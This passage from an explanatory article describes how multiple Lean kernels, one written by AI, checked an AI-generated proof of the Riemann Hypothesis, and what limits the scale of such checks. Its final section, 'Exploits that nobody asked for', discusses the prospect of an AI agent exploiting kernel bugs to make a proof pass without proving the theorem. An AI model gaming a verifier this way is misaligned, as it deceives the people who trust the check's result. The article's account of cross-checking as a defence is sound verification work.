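| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
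| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | Declined |

In the last row, the older versions stopped without giving a verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof, not because they found an error. This is consistent with con-leche's guarantee that it never accepts a false theorem, since it does not guarantee that it accepts every correct proof.

Con-leche also compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which was in a separate file, and the two matched. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The communities listed kernels that had checked the file, including the official one, con-leche, con-ron and several by outside developers.

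So AI wrote the proof and one of the main kernels that checked it, and helped to run the checks. Shared mistakes are less of a concern here than with LLM judges, because the official kernel and nanoda would also have had to accept a false proof, and neither relies on con-leche's consistency proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat the checks.

That last condition may become harder to meet. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for the full comparison. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The current way of running outside kernels does not scale to that size, so Lean's developers want to let these kernels recheck only the parts that have changed.

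### Exploits that nobody asked for

Many of these precautions guard against a model that exploits a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner calls this concern theoretical, and in December had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

This is one expert's experience, not a systematic search. An exploit that worked would look like a valid proof until someone ran a kernel that rejected it, and many users see only the official kernel's result. The developers can learn of such cases only if people run the other kernels too, and de Moura asks users to report any proof that some kernels accept and others reject.
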